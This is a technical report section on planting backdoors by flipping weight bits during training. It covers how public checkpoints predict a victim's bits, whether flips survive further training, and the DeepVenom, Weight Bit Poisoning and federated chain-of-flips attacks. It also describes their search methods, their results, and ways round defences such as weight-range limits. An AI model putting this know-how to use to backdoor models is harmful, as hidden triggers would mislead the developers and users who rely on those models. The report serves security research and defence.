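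Some runs keep no master weights, so the optimiser updates the bfloat16 weights directly, and rounding discards any update too small to change the stored value. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, calls this a common default and measured its effect on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. After 600 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7, 99% of the weights still had their starting values. At 5 × 10^−6 the figure was about 90%, and at 5 × 10^−5 it was between 36% and 46%. With 32-bit master weights, practically every weight had changed. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reports that the share of bfloat16 weights that change in a step grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate until it levels off.

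If the victim fine-tunes a public model in this way, the attacker can download the public model and know most of the victim's weights exactly. The frozen weights are also the larger ones, since a larger weight needs a larger update to change. Flipping an exponent bit changes a weight in proportion to its size, so these are often the weights an attacker would most want to know.

### How long a copy stays useful

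Small changes build up over thousands of steps. Shiromani compared released checkpoints from before and after each stage of training for several language models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table combines those results with the one-step figures above. "Movement" is the overall size of the change in the weights as a percentage of their size. Preference training trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

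| Stage | 16-bit weights that change in one step | bfloat16 weights identical at the end | Movement | Estimated share of weights with a new exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (long stretches) | About 15% in GPT-2 Medium | 0% | 37–38% | About half |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Up to a sixth near 0.02, by calculation | 1% | 15–16% | About a fifth |
| Preference training | Not measured | 26–79% | 0.04–0.14% | About 1 in 700 |
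| Reinforcement learning | 0.6–3% | 53–79% | 0.06–0.15% | About 1 in 700 |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes every weight moves by the same percentage and that weights are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one power of two and the next. A weight that moves by 0.1% then has about a 1 in 700 chance of crossing a power of two, which changes its exponent. Small weights tend to move by a larger percentage than large ones, so the calculation underestimates the chance for small weights and overestimates it for large ones.

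An attacker who targets exponent bits could therefore rely on a checkpoint from the start of reinforcement learning or preference training until the end of that stage. In a set of 84 such bits, all would probably still have the expected value. A very long run can make the checkpoint less reliable. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) lists one reinforcement-learning run that left only 36.3% of the weights unchanged. It too found that reinforcement learning consistently leaves many more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does.

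After supervised fine-tuning, the starting checkpoint is a poorer guide to the model's bits. Almost every weight has changed at least slightly, and perhaps one exponent in five is different. An attack that needs a single flip would still have a fair chance of finding its bit unchanged, but one that needs dozens would almost certainly find that some had changed.

A copy goes out of date fastest during pretraining, but even then it does so gradually. In the later part of Olmo 3's main pretraining phase, Shiromani found that the weights moved by about 10% over 30,000 steps, which would change the exponent of roughly one weight in seven. Ten times as many steps produced only about two and a half times as much movement. Extrapolating back to 1,000 steps gives a movement of about 2.6%, with one exponent in 27 changed. An attack on the lowest exponent bit of 84 weights would therefore lose about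 3 flips after 1,000 steps and 12 after 30,000.

Developers typically save a checkpoint every few hundred steps, according to Peng and colleagues, so a thief who stole the latest one would have fairly recent weights. An attack that depends on exact mantissa bits would fail much sooner. A 2.6% change moves a weight of 0.02 by about four bfloat16 values, so the lowest mantissa bits in the stolen copy would no longer be a reliable guide to those in the model being trained.

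Comparisons of saved checkpoints also show this split between exponent and mantissa. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (2025) reports that in BLOOM, an open language model, bits in most positions flipped between checkpoints. The two exceptions, counting from the lowest mantissa bit, were the fourth-lowest and the top exponent bits, which Cai and colleagues also found to be stable. In *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025), the mantissa differences between successive checkpoints of Amber, another open model, compressed to only 69–92% of their original size, so they contained few regular patterns. The checkpoints as a whole became easier to compress as training went on, so a copy taken late in pretraining should go out of date more slowly than an early one.

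An attacker with a copy from before preference training could have nearly every exponent right and still misjudge how the finished model will respond to a flip. Preference training moves the weights by about a thousandth of their size, but Shiromani found that it changed a model's outputs hundreds to thousands of times as much as a random change of the same size would. Cai and colleagues tested bits across separate fine-tuning runs rather than across successive checkpoints of one run, so their results do not show how quickly a flip's effect becomes unpredictable.

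## Does a flipped bit survive further training?

After an attacker flips the right bit, the victim's program may run thousands more training steps before it saves the final checkpoint. During those steps, the program may overwrite the altered value with a clean copy, or the optimiser may gradually correct it.

### Which copy of the weight matters

Large training runs usually store each weight twice, as a 32-bit master weight and a bfloat16 working copy. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement in its main tests. At each step, the program makes new working copies from the master weights and uses them to compute the gradients. The optimiser then uses the gradients to update its running averages and the master weights.

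A flip in a working copy lasts for one step at most, because the program rewrites every bfloat16 value at each step, even though most of them stay the same.

Before that happens, the wrong value can distort one gradient. Take the two-weight network from earlier, with weights of 2 and 0.126 and a learning rate of 0.001. A normal step lowers the second master weight to about 0.1235. If a flip changes the working copy of that weight to 0.504 just before the step, the output moves further from the right answer, the gradient rises from 2.504 to 4.016, and the master weight ends at about 0.1220. The flip raised the working copy by 0.378 but left the master weight only 0.0015 lower than a normal step would have, because training adjusts weights in the direction that reduces the loss.

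| Where the flip lands | When the altered value disappears | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary buffer for updates | At the next step, when the program resets the buffer | Nothing lasting, according to Cai and colleagues |
| bfloat16 working copy | At the next step, when the program remakes the copy | One distorted gradient |
| Optimiser's running averages | Gradually, over tens to thousands of steps | Weights that moved too far or not far enough in the meantime |
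| Master weight | Only if training moves the weight back | The change itself |

Cai and colleagues encountered this difference when they built DeepVenom, an attack on fine-tuning. They traced how PyTorch, a widely used training library, manages memory on an ordinary processor. The victim used 32-bit weights throughout, so one copy served as both master and working copy. PyTorch allocates that copy when the model loads and updates it until the run ends. It computes the updates in separate scratch memory, which it resets at every step. Flips in the scratch memory had no lasting effect on the weights, so DeepVenom targets the weights themselves.

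Errors in the optimiser's running averages also carry forward. Adam keeps one average of recent gradients and another of their squares. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) uses a version of Adam in which each step keeps 90% of the old gradient average and 99.9% of the old squared average. An error in the gradient average therefore halves about every 7 steps, and an error in the squared average about every 693. If a flip quadruples the gradient average for one weight, the error moves that weight by roughly an extra 27 times the learning rate before it fades. At a learning rate of 0.00002, that is about 0.0005, less than a hundredth of the change from flipping a weight directly from 0.02 to 0.08.

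### A simple model of recovery

A flip in a master weight lasts until training reverses it. The simplest way to see how long that takes is to treat the loss as a bowl. Suppose a single weight w has a best value w*, and the loss is

loss = ½ λ (w − w*)²

where λ, the curvature, says how steep the bowl is. The gradient is λ(w − w*). Subtracting the learning rate η times the gradient gives

new error = (1 − ηλ) × old error

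where the error is the distance from w*. If a flip turns a settled weight of 0.02 into 0.08, the error starts at 0.06 and shrinks by the same factor at every step. After t steps, (1 − ηλ)^t of it remains.

| ηλ | Steps for the error to halve | Share left after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | Practically none |
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.7% |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 61% |
| 0 | It never halves | 100% |

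The last row describes a flat direction, where changing the weight does not affect the loss. The gradient there is zero, so it does not push the weight back.

A real network has millions of weights, and the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Flipping a group of bits moves the weights in both kinds of direction. Training soon reverses the movement in the steep directions, but the movement in the flat ones can last for the rest of the run.

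Backdoors tend to lie in flat regions of the victim's loss. That loss measures only performance on clean examples, none of which contain the trigger, so training corrects the flips only to the extent that they hurt clean performance. The attacker has deliberately chosen flips that hurt it very little.

In the bowl model, the part of the bit search that protects clean accuracy also favours flips that training is slow to undo. An error of 0.06 raises the loss by ½ × λ × 0.0036, so if the attacker accepts a rise of at most 0.001, λ can be at most about 0.56. With DeepVenom's usual victim learning rate of 0.00002, the error would then take at least 62,000 steps to halve.

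### Where real training differs

Real backdoors can fade much faster than this, partly because of Adam. In the bowl model, steps shrink with the gradient, but Adam's steps stay about the size of the learning rate however small the gradient is. At 0.00002 per step, Adam could undo a change of 0.06 in 3,000 steps if the gradient kept the same sign. If the sign varies between batches, the weight wanders instead of returning to its original value.

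Many optimisers also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the loss depends on it. This process is very slow. For the largest model that Altenbernd and colleagues trained, weight decay alone would take about 350,000 steps to halve a weight, even at the highest learning rate. It also pulls the weight towards zero, not necessarily towards its value before the flip.

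Learning rates usually fall towards the end of a run. Xia and colleagues lowered theirs to a tenth of its peak, which would make recovery in the bowl model ten times slower. A late flip has fewer steps to fade, and each step corrects less of it.

If a run keeps no higher-precision master copy of the weights, rounding can prevent training from undoing a flip. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.08 are about 0.0005 apart, so at a learning rate of 0.00002, rounding would probably erase every update to a weight that a flip had raised to 0.08, leaving it there for the rest of the run.

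Finally, training can disable the backdoor even if the flipped weight stays the same. The trigger works through a chain of neurons, and changes to other weights can break that chain. Researchers therefore have to test the finished model with the trigger, because measuring how far the flipped weight has moved back doesn't show whether the backdoor still works.

### Fading after one round, lasting after many

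Cai and colleagues ran that test on four combinations of image classifier and task. They flipped one group of bits partway through fine-tuning, usually at the midpoint, and let training continue on clean data. The attack success rate rose sharply after the flips and then declined. The two lowest final rates were 51.5% for VGG16 and 36.5% for ResNet-50, about 2,000 steps after the flips.

Even these figures may overstate how much of the flips' effect remained. In DeepVenom's main experiment, the trigger alone fooled an unflipped ResNet-50 58.6% of the time and an unflipped VGG16 18%. The comparison is inexact because the attack redesigns its trigger in each round, but the ResNet-50 flips may have been contributing nothing by the end.

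The full attack flips bits in several rounds. The attacker rehearses on substitute models, checking the backdoor every 100 steps and flipping another group of bits whenever the success rate has dropped below 97%. The attacker then applies the same schedule of flips to the victim. Most of the flips come early. VGG16 needed 12 in the first round and 7 more over six later rounds, while ResNet-50 needed 49 over 17 rounds. The gaps between rounds grew longer as the backdoor stabilised, and the final success rates were 98.8% for VGG16 and 99.8% for ResNet-50.

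Some of that improvement could be due to timing, since the last flips had less time to fade. To check, Cai and colleagues kept training two of the victim models, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, on clean data for half as long again as the original fine-tuning. The success rate fell by only 1.3%. Neither model was among the two in which the backdoor had faded most after a single round, so the results are not directly comparable. The vision transformer gives clearer evidence of persistence, because its trigger achieved only 1.5% without flips, so nearly all of its 97% success rate came from them.

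DeepVenom also succeeded less often when the victim's learning rate was higher, as the bowl model would predict. Averaged over five combinations of model and task, its success rate was 98.7% at a learning rate of 0.00001, 97.8% at 0.00002 and 85.5% at 0.00005. The weakest results came from the vision transformer, at 72.9%, and a ResNet-18 trained on house numbers, at 77.1%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the house-number backdoor faded faster because the victim's settings differed from the attacker's. A difference in settings can't explain the drop at 0.00005, because that was the attacker's own learning rate. Faster forgetting fits the results better, although a higher rate also makes separately trained models drift further apart.

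The house-number attack had only three rounds, which left a long stretch of training without reinforcement. When the attacker started at the beginning of fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell from 95.8% to 84.7%. For VGG16, starting at any point in the first 90% of the run changed the result by less than 2%.

*WBP*, by Cai, Zhang and colleagues, reports the longest test. Their attack, Weight Bit Poisoning, chooses its bits from the public starting model and flips one every 50 steps. They extended fine-tuning from 5,000 steps to 50,000 on four image classifiers trained to recognise traffic signs. The attack's average success rate was still 97.5%, a drop of 2.4%. The largest of the four attacks used 61 flips, so its last flip came at about step 3,050. The backdoor then lasted through nearly 47,000 steps of clean training.

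This backdoor is untargeted, so its trigger only has to produce a wrong answer, which is easier than producing one particular label, as DeepVenom has to. The networks also classified about 99% of the clean traffic signs correctly, so most examples would have produced very small gradients in the later steps. The weights of a model that still had a lot to learn would have kept changing.

High learning rates weakened some Weight Bit Poisoning backdoors too. On one vision transformer, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 80.3% at 0.00005, while on VGG16 and ResNet-18 it stayed at 100%. Converting a backdoored VGG16 to 8-bit weights after fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate by less than 0.1%, so the backdoor can also survive the rounding that often precedes deployment.

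All of these experiments fine-tuned image classifiers. They do not show whether a backdoor would survive language model pretraining, which can take several hundred thousand steps and changes the weights much more than fine-tuning does.

### What random faults do to language models in training

The closest evidence for language models comes from research on silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. The faults in these studies are accidental or random and affect the calculations rather than the stored master weights. The studies therefore show how training responds to untargeted errors, but they are an imperfect guide to what a flip in a master weight would do.

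In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, with every source of randomness fixed, so any difference could only come from the faults. On the worst machine, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the true gradient's size. During pretraining, the loss was nearly identical on all the machines, yet the weights drifted steadily away from those of the healthy run.

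The drift happened at a similar rate on most machines, although some produced far more faults than others. One machine matched the healthy run exactly for 450 steps and then diverged quickly. Ma and colleagues conclude that the faults only push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss determines how fast the paths separate. The bowl model can't reproduce this, because errors in a bowl never grow. In a real network, a small disturbance can permanently change the weights without affecting the model's performance.

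Fine-tuning gave more varied results. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks. Most of the models from faulty machines scored about as well as the one from the healthy machine, and the faults changed no more answers than reshuffling the training data did. But on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task, the loss spiked on three machines. Two of those models recovered. The third spiked near the end of training and finished with an accuracy of zero, compared with 91% on the healthy machine.

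In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) measured how often each outcome occurs in 7,664 completed pretraining runs of two small GPT-2 models. They simulated a permanently defective processor whose faults recurred at rates from one step in a thousand to every step. They judged the results by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and counted a change of up to 1% as no change. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

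| Number format | Perplexity unchanged | Perplexity changed | Run crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit floating point | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Faults in up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, and damage appeared only when at least 5% of steps had faults. Even with a fault in every step, the median FP16 run ended with a perplexity of 28.58, almost the same as the 28.54 without faults. But the worst 5% of those runs ended at 192 or higher. Faults that began early in training did more damage than those that began later.

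Tyagi and colleagues also found that the weights never returned to the values they would have had without the fault. Some models with normal perplexity scored lower on two language-comprehension tests, so normal perplexity does not prove that a fault had no effect.

Altenbernd and colleagues varied the position of the faulty bit in a Llama-style model with 60 million parameters and found that only flips in exponent bits measurably affected the loss. In a follow-up experiment, every faulty run ended with different weights from the clean run, whether or not its loss had changed. A fault lasting one step left the final loss at 4.30, the same as without it, and one lasting nine steps raised it to 4.35.

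The same study shows that a distorted gradient can affect training after the step that produced it, because Adam's gradient average carries the error into later updates and temporarily raises the loss. Most training programs limit the damage by clipping, which scales down any unusually large gradient. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned clipping off, one corrupted gradient made Adam's average of squared gradients infinite, so the updates shrank to zero and training stalled. In a stress test with clipping on, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps, but that test used the kinds of fault that had done the most harm in earlier experiments.

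A large spike in the loss does not always mean lasting damage. Xia and colleagues found that some faults in the network's intermediate values caused big jumps that soon faded. Other faults barely changed the loss at first but left the model worse at the end of training.

### What an attacker would get from random flips

These outcomes are of little use to someone who wants a backdoor. A random fault usually leaves performance unchanged, sometimes degrades it and occasionally ruins the model. None of the studies reports a fault that created a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger.

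Random flips in stored weights produce a similar pattern, at least in a finished model. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped 3 in every 10,000 weight bits of OPT-125M, a small language model stored in 8-bit integers, or roughly 200,000 bits per trial. Perplexity stayed below 100 in 474 of 500 trials and was usually close to normal. In the other 26, the model collapsed. In the collapses Liu and Chen traced, a single flip was enough to reproduce the failure, and it affected a weight that multiplies an unusually large internal signal.

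Bit flips are riskier in floating-point weights, because flipping a top exponent bit can wreck training. If each of a weight's 32 bits is equally likely to flip, an attacker has about a 50% chance of hitting a top exponent bit within 22 flips.

Hitting a useful bit by luck would take far longer. OneFlip, the single-flip attack on finished classifiers, found 789 last-layer weights with a suitable exponent in its CIFAR-10 network, each with one bit worth flipping. The network has about 350 million weight bits, so a random flip would hit one of those 789 bits about once in 450,000 attempts. The attacker would also have to find out which weight had changed, because OneFlip designs its trigger around the neuron feeding that weight.

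## Can an attacker choose bits from a public starting model?

Two published attacks, DeepVenom and Weight Bit Poisoning, plant backdoors by flipping weight bits while the victim's model is training. Both depend on the victim fine-tuning a public model that the attacker can also download, because the attacker never learns the victim's current weights. Most weights keep the same exponent during fine-tuning, so an exponent bit that the attacker chooses using the public model usually still has the expected value in the victim's memory.

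One research group based mainly at the University of Central Florida published both attacks in 2024. The attacks differ in what the attacker is assumed to know and in their results.

| | DeepVenom | Weight Bit Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's starting model | Known | Known |
| Victim's task | Known | Unknown |
| Data the attacker holds | 5% of the victim's training data | 256 images from the public model's original task |
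| What the trigger causes | A label the attacker chose | A wrong label the attacker can't choose |
| Bit flips | 11 to 49 | 11 to 48 |
| Average attack success rate | 97.8% | 99.3% |

### Aiming at features instead of the last layer

The attacker knows least about the victim's last layer, which starts from random weights. Cai and colleagues therefore designed DeepVenom to act on the layer before it. In ResNet-18, that layer has 512 output neurons, whose values represent a picture's visual features.

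The attacker fine-tunes a substitute on the small sample of the victim's data and looks for neurons that are much more active for the target category than for the others. For example, if the target category is birds, a neuron that averages 3.0 on bird pictures and 0.5 on everything else scores 2.5. Cai and colleagues call the highest-scoring ones signature neurons and use 20 of them in ResNet-18, 50 in the vision transformer, and 100 in VGG16 and ResNet-50.

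The victim's network started from the same public weights, so roughly the same neurons in it should respond to birds. Its new last layer can only recognise birds from the features it receives, so high values in those neurons should raise the score for "bird" whatever weights the layer ends up with.

The attacker then designs the trigger, a patch covering about 10% of the picture for VGG16 and the ResNets and 0.5% for the transformer. An optimisation adjusts the patch's pixels to drive up the signature neurons, and the bit search looks for flips that drive them higher still. The search tries to reduce

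loss = shortfall of the signature neurons on triggered images + error on clean images

with equal weight on the two terms. It shortlists and tests bits much as progressive bit search does, but keeps the flip that lowers the loss most. It considers ten candidates per layer, all among the three lowest exponent bits, and stops when the trigger works 97% of the time or the list reaches 20 flips.

### Five substitutes and several rounds

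Separately fine-tuned copies of a model don't always use the same neurons for a category, so a backdoor built on one substitute may work poorly on the victim. DeepVenom's attacker therefore fine-tunes five substitutes in parallel, each with its own random last layer, and looks for one trigger and one list of flips that work on all of them.

Each substitute keeps its own set of signature neurons. The trigger search averages the loss over all five substitutes, and the bit search averages their gradients. The bit search accepts a bit only if its value allows the planned flip in every substitute. A bit that is 0 in five separately trained substitutes is very likely to be 0 in the victim's model too. Cai and colleagues found that five substitutes gave a 12% higher success rate on the victim than one did.

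The attacker prepares a group of flips this way for each round of the attack. Cai and colleagues suggest that the small later groups only correct a backdoor that the first group has already created. The vision transformer was an exception, with a second group nearly as large as the first, because its first 20 flips brought the success rate on the substitutes to only about 70%.

### What DeepVenom achieved

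Cai and colleagues attacked ten separately fine-tuned victims for each of five pairs of model and dataset.

| Victim's model and task | Parameters | Bit flips | Success, trigger alone | Success, trigger and flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, traffic signs | 138 million | 19 | 18.0% | 98.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11 million | 15 | 46.6% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 11 million | 11 | 53.5% | 95.8% |
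| ResNet-50, satellite images | 23 million | 49 | 58.6% | 99.8% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 86 million | 47 | 1.5% | 97.0% |

The flips reduced clean accuracy by 0.1% on average, too little for the victim to notice. The average attack success rate of 97.8% reflects the flips and the trigger together, with the flips adding about 62 percentage points. The flips' contribution varied widely across models, and on the three ResNets the trigger alone supplied about half of the success rate.

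The attack worked less well when the victim's training differed from the attacker's rehearsal. Both normally used the Adam optimiser. When the victim used plain gradient descent instead, the success rate averaged 92% at a learning rate of 0.0005 and 84% at 0.001. The worst result was 58.0%, for the house-number model at the higher rate. The trigger alone had reached 53.5% on that model under the normal settings, so the bit flips may have added very little here.

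A shortage of data hurt the attack more. With 3% of the victim's training data instead of 5%, the success rate stayed above 95% on both models tested. With 2%, it fell to 87.4% on ResNet-18 and 65.0% on the vision transformer. With 1%, it fell to 47.8% on ResNet-18, about what a trigger achieves on that model with no flips, and 40.2% on the transformer. The standard deviation on the transformer at 1% was 37 points, so some runs must have worked well and others hardly at all.

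One percent of CIFAR-100 is only about five images per category. Cai and colleagues think that is too few to reliably identify the neurons that characterise a category, and the rest of the attack depends on choosing those neurons correctly. A company might be able to keep an attacker from getting 5% of its fine-tuning data if the data is private, but not if it is public.

DeepVenom needs only a rough idea of the victim's progress, but an attack that starts when fine-tuning is almost over may not have time for its later rounds. Attacks that started this late had a success rate of 87.2% on the satellite-image model and 88.2% on the house-number model.

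### A backdoor for any task

DeepVenom requires the attacker to know what task the victim is training the model to do. Weight Bit Poisoning removes that requirement. The attacker prepares one trigger and one list of bit flips on the public model, without fine-tuning any substitute models, and uses them against anyone who fine-tunes that model.

Cai and colleagues first tried to adapt an older kind of attack, in which someone publishes a poisoned model for others to download. The publisher retrains the model so that any input with the trigger produces the same preset pattern in the outputs of the second-to-last layer, which are called the input's representation. If normal pictures produce nothing like that pattern, any last layer that a user adds later will probably misclassify pictures with the trigger.

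Retraining can adjust every weight to reach such a pattern, but a few bit flips can't. On VGG16, the attack success rate was only 1.8% after 500 flips. A later comparison tested this baseline with the same trigger optimisation as Weight Bit Poisoning, on four networks under six training settings. The baseline's success rate averaged 23.4% with 500 flips, while Weight Bit Poisoning averaged 98.0% with 11 to 48 flips.

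The difference comes from the goal of the search. To make a classifier go wrong, the representation of a triggered picture only has to move far enough from those of clean pictures, in any direction. A search that aims for one preset point uses flips on movement that doesn't increase that distance. Weight Bit Poisoning instead chooses each flip by how much it separates triggered pictures from clean ones.

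### Maximum mean discrepancy

The attack needs a way to measure how far apart two sets of representations are. It uses maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two distributions. Take a class of functions, and for each function f compare its average value on the two sets. MMD is the largest gap that any function in the class can produce:

MMD = largest value of (average of f over set A − average of f over set B)

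For a suitable class of functions, this gap is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The class can also be chosen so that nobody has to search through the functions one by one, because the answer depends only on a similarity score k, called a kernel. The score is 1 for two identical items and approaches 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

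Suppose each representation is a single number, and the similarity of a and b is e^(−|a − b|), a simple version of the kernel that Weight Bit Poisoning uses. Two clean pictures have the representations 0 and 1.

| Triggered representations | Similarity within each set | Similarity between the sets | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.684 | 0.172 | 1.02 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.684 | 0.009 | 1.35 |

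Most of the increase comes from the first move. Once the sets are well apart, separating them further adds little, so extra flips that only do this are hardly worth making.

Comparing the averages of the two sets would be simpler, but it can miss a real difference. If every clean picture has the representation 0, and half the triggered ones have −1 and the other half have 1, both averages are 0, but MMD² is 0.83.

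### Choosing and trimming the list of flips

The search alternates between the trigger and the bits. It first adjusts the trigger's pixels to increase the MMD between triggered and clean images. It then picks the one flip that most reduces

loss = 1 − MMD²(triggered, clean) + MMD²(clean after the flips, clean before them)

The last term keeps the network's response to ordinary images close to the original. The search takes its candidates from the weights with the largest product of gradient and weight, because flipping an exponent bit changes a weight in proportion to its size. Like DeepVenom, it covers only the three lowest exponent bits.

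Because this procedure adds flips one at a time and never removes any, later flips can make earlier ones unnecessary. A second stage removes these. It scores the list by its total effect plus three times its average effect per flip, and drops a flip if the list scores higher without it. With 50 flips on the list, it drops a flip if doing so lowers the total effect by less than about 0.1%, and with ten flips left, the threshold is 2.5%. Trimming cut the average number of flips from 49.6 to 26.2, while the success rate fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

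Cai and colleagues tested six networks, each fine-tuned on four different tasks with the same list of flips.

| Public model | Parameters | Flips before trimming | Flips after trimming | Average success after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 61 | 27 | 99.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 27 | 11 | 99.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8 million | 37 | 26 | 98.4% |
| EfficientNet | 5 million | 58 | 16 | 99.5% |
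| ViT | 86 million | 50 | 29 | 100% |
| DeiT | 86 million | 65 | 48 | 98.9% |

These rates look better than DeepVenom's, but they count any wrong answer as a success. In each of the four traffic-sign models examined more closely, the triggered pictures all ended up in a single category, which differed from model to model. The attacker can't choose this category because it depends on the victim's last layer, which is settled after the attacker has finished planning. That may be acceptable to an attacker who only wants a classifier to fail on demand, but making a stop sign read as a speed limit requires DeepVenom, and therefore knowledge of the task and some of the data.

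### The limits of the tests

Both attacks target image classifiers with 5 million to 138 million parameters. Both also assume that the attacker can run an ordinary program on the victim's physical machine, as can happen when customers share a cloud server, so neither works as described against a victim that doesn't share its machines.

The complete DeepVenom attack, with real Rowhammer flips, ran only against models training on CPUs. Cai and colleagues defend this choice by noting that fine-tuning is light work and that people do run it on CPUs. They also repeated the experiment on an NVIDIA A40 GPU, changing the weight bits in software, and the success rates differed by less than 1.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the chosen bits would work on a GPU if an attacker could flip them, but the experiment didn't test whether an attacker could.

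The 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted DeepVenom and published its reviewers' doubts with the paper. The reviewers praised the tests on real hardware but thought that the assumptions about sharing a machine, holding part of the dataset and knowing the timing "could be hard to satisfy in practice". They also listed the restriction to ordinary processors as a concern. Weight Bit Poisoning avoids the dataset problem because its attacker needs none of the victim's data, but it still assumes a shared machine.

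### Defences and replies

An exponent flip often enlarges a weight beyond the normal range for its layer. A training program can defend against this by limiting every weight to the range found in the public model. When Cai and colleagues added this limit, DeepVenom's average success rate on two models fell to 39.7%. The rate was 17.7% on VGG16, where the flips added nothing to the effect of the trigger alone, and 61.7% on ResNet-18, where they still had some effect.

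The attacker can respond by applying the same limit to the substitutes, so that the search finds flips that work within it. The success rate then recovered to between 91% and 92%, but VGG16 needed 52 flips instead of 19 and ResNet-18 needed 46 instead of 15. An informed attacker can still succeed when the weights are limited, but the attack is harder because it takes about three times as many flips and each one needs a suitable memory cell.

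To defend against Weight Bit Poisoning more selectively, the group tested locking the most critical weights so that any flip in them is immediately reversed. A program could do this with error-correcting codes in software or by keeping those weights in protected memory. Locking the top 1,000 weights reduced the attack success rate to 3.9% on ResNet-18 and 1.8% on DenseNet-121. These low rates suggest that the trigger does very little by itself on those two networks. On VGG16 and EfficientNet, the same defence lowered the success rate by only about 30%.

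One thousand weights is less than 0.01% of ResNet-18, so locking them would add little overhead. Cai and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows which weights are locked and searches among the rest. DeepVenom's recovery from the weight limit suggests that such an attacker would do better.

Tools that scan finished models for backdoors did poorly. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small pattern that forces some particular label, detected 7.1% of the Weight Bit Poisoning backdoors in models fine-tuned from VGG16. Another scanner, K-Arm, flagged three of the four traffic-sign models but misidentified what the backdoor did. For VGG16, it reported that sign 6 would turn into sign 5, but the trigger turned every sign into sign 38. Flagging a model could still be enough if its owner discards every flagged model, but K-Arm missed the backdoor in EfficientNet.

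Researchers have also built defences specifically against bit flips. Aegis adds small classifiers inside the network to detect abnormal signals, and NeuroPots plants decoy weights that attract an attacker's flips and guards them closely. Both protect a finished model whose weights stay fixed. Cai and colleagues point out that neither can be applied directly to training, when the weights are supposed to change.

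### What happens when several participants train one model

*Model Poisoning Against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips* (Vuillod, Hector and colleagues, 2026), the main follow-up, applies Weight Bit Poisoning to federated learning. In federated learning, several participants each train a copy of a model on their own data, and a central server averages the results. The paper assumes that the attacker shares a machine with one participant. In its main tests there are ten participants, and the server picks five at random for each round.

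The original attack failed in this setting because averaging dilutes the flips. Suppose a flip raises a weight from 0.02 to 0.32 in one copy, while the other four copies keep it near 0.02. The average is 0.08, so the sixteenfold change shrinks to fourfold. The server sends 0.08 to everyone. When the attacked participant next takes part, a second flip of the same bit raises its copy to 1.28, which brings the new average to 0.32, the value the attacker wanted.

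Vuillod and colleagues plan such chains in advance from the public model, assuming the other participants' values stay close to the last average. Their lists grew from 36–42 flips to 165–202, spread over 19 to 24 rounds with no more than ten flips in each. The attack success rate passed 80% on all three networks. On ResNet-18 it was 94% after 500 rounds, long after the last flip. With 100 participants, ten per round, the attack on ResNet-18 needed 347 flips. Vuillod and colleagues simulated all of these flips in software.

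The study also directly measures how well a public model predicts the bits of a model in training, by counting how many of the planned flips targeted a bit that had the expected value.

| Learning rate | Up to ten flips per round | One flip per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.001 | 97.6% | 84.3% |
| 0.005 | 87.9% | 62.6% |

An attacker who makes one flip per round takes much longer to finish, so the later flips land on weights that have moved further from the public ones. At a learning rate of 0.01, the attack usually failed and noticeably disrupted ordinary training. Vuillod and colleagues conclude that such attacks are feasible only if certain bits stay stable, and that DeepVenom also relied on this stability by using particularly low learning rates. They advise defenders to choose the highest learning rate that still trains the model well. This adds no overhead, but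 defenders can't raise the rate far, since training became unstable at 0.007 in their tests.

A standard defence in federated learning scales down any participant's contribution that exceeds a set size. A strict enough limit blocked the attack. An adapted version of the attack evaded most limits by making several smaller changes to the same weight in one round, but it needed about four times as many flips. Vuillod and colleagues consider that version unrealistic with Rowhammer, which can't reliably flip several chosen bits so close together.

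Apart from this study, recent work on bit-flip backdoors, such as OneFlip by Li and colleagues and ROBBIN by Roy and colleagues, has mostly returned to attacking finished models.

### Commercial models with a public start

Several companies now sell language models that they trained from public weights. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model built from Kimi K2.5, a public Chinese model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Wu (2026) reports for the news agency Xinhua, in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, that Composer 2.5 started from the same model and that the software companies Cognition and Cosine also build on Kimi models. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* introduces a legal model trained from the newer Kimi K3. Thomson Reuters built its Thomson models from two public Qwen models in three months, using at most 368 NVIDIA B200 processors.

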